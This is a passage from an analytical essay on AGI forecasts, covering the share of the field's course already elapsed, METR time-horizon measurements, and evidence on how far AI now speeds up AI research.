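| Metaculus | First general AI | 2032 | 92% | 53% |
| AI Impacts | Machines better at every task | 2042 | 81% | 19% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 74% | 8% |
| AI Impacts | All occupations automatable | 2098 | 49% | under 0.1% |

Measured in years, nearly all of these forecasts put the field late in its course, and the most distant one puts it about halfway. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also gave a 20 per cent chance that AGI won't come before 2100, in which case the field is less than 49 per cent of the way through.

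Part of this lateness comes from the field's age alone. If people always expected AGI in twenty years, they would have thought the field was a third of the way to AGI in 1966, 60 per cent in 1986 and 78 per cent in 2026, even though they expected the same wait each time. Simon's 1960 forecast put the four-year-old field at least 14 per cent of the way there. If AGI comes in 2042, the true figure was about 5 per cent.

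If yearly effort keeps growing at 11 per cent, most of the work lies ahead unless AGI comes within about six and a half years. If AGI comes in 2042, four fifths of the years leading to it have passed, but only a fifth of the work is done. The figure for 2098 is less meaningful, since yearly effort would have to grow about 1,800-fold by then. If every doubling of total work brings a similar amount of progress, as Davidson assumes, the share of years is a better guide than the share of work.

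If the nearer forecasts for AGI are right, AI can be near its beginning only if its course continues past AGI. Extending the course to superintelligence adds little time if superintelligence follows AGI as quickly as the AI Futures Project expects. If the course ended with superintelligence in 2034, the date from the project's December model, the field would still be 90 per cent of the way through. The course would have to last until 2656 for 2026 to fall within its first tenth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats human-level AGI as a stage on the way to something much more capable, but also considers it possible that progress with current methods will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

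### Evidence that progress is speeding up

The nearest forecast dates depend on progress accelerating, above all through AI speeding up the research that improves it. The best-known measurements of the pace of progress come from METR, which times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

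METR later found that a modelling choice had inflated the recent values by up to 20 per cent. Other estimates from 2026, including one from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the recent doubling time at about four months, still much shorter than the long-run figure of more than six months. In May METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because METR's tasks are too short. The measure is therefore of little use for judging whether progress has sped up since.

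The horizon would have to double about 3.3 times to grow from 16 hours to 160, roughly a month of work. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested the model, that would happen around April 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, and around February 2028 if it doubles every seven. Neither date is a forecast of AGI, because a model that succeeds half the time on month-long programming tasks may still fail at work that is harder to specify and check than software.

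Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, with people supervising, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so this is weak evidence about the exact share, but the increase is large enough that some of it is probably real. The same month its head, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article reports that he called for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate the models. If companies or governments act on that call, the forecast dates for AGI will become later for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to build.

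A 26 per cent share would not speed up research much by itself. If AI instantly did tasks that used to take 26 per cent of researchers' time, the other 74 per cent would still take as long as before, so research would go at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. At a share of 90 per cent the limit is 10 times, and at 99 per cent it is 100 times. Because the remaining human tasks set this limit, some forecasters expect little visible acceleration until AI does almost all the research, and then a great deal at once.

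Those tasks seem to be the difficult ones. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", but said that people still set its research priorities. More than half of the intern's successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that the agents were better at carrying out research than at judging it.

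For progress to feed on itself, AI's contribution to research must also grow faster than the research gets harder. *From AGI to ASI* identifies this as the basic difficulty in predicting how much AI will accelerate science. If AI's contribution only keeps pace, progress can be rapid and steady without becoming explosive.

Broad measures of AI capability so far seem to be rising at a steady rate. Epoch AI's combined score for the best model rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, about 16 points a year, close to its usual 14. Claude's reported share of Anthropic's research rose from almost nothing to a quarter over the same period, with no obvious effect on the trend. But companies take months to develop a model, so the models released by September 2026 benefited little from research that AI led that summer. If AI-led research is speeding up progress, the effect should start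 to appear in the models of 2027, when the AI Futures Project now expects the intelligence explosion.
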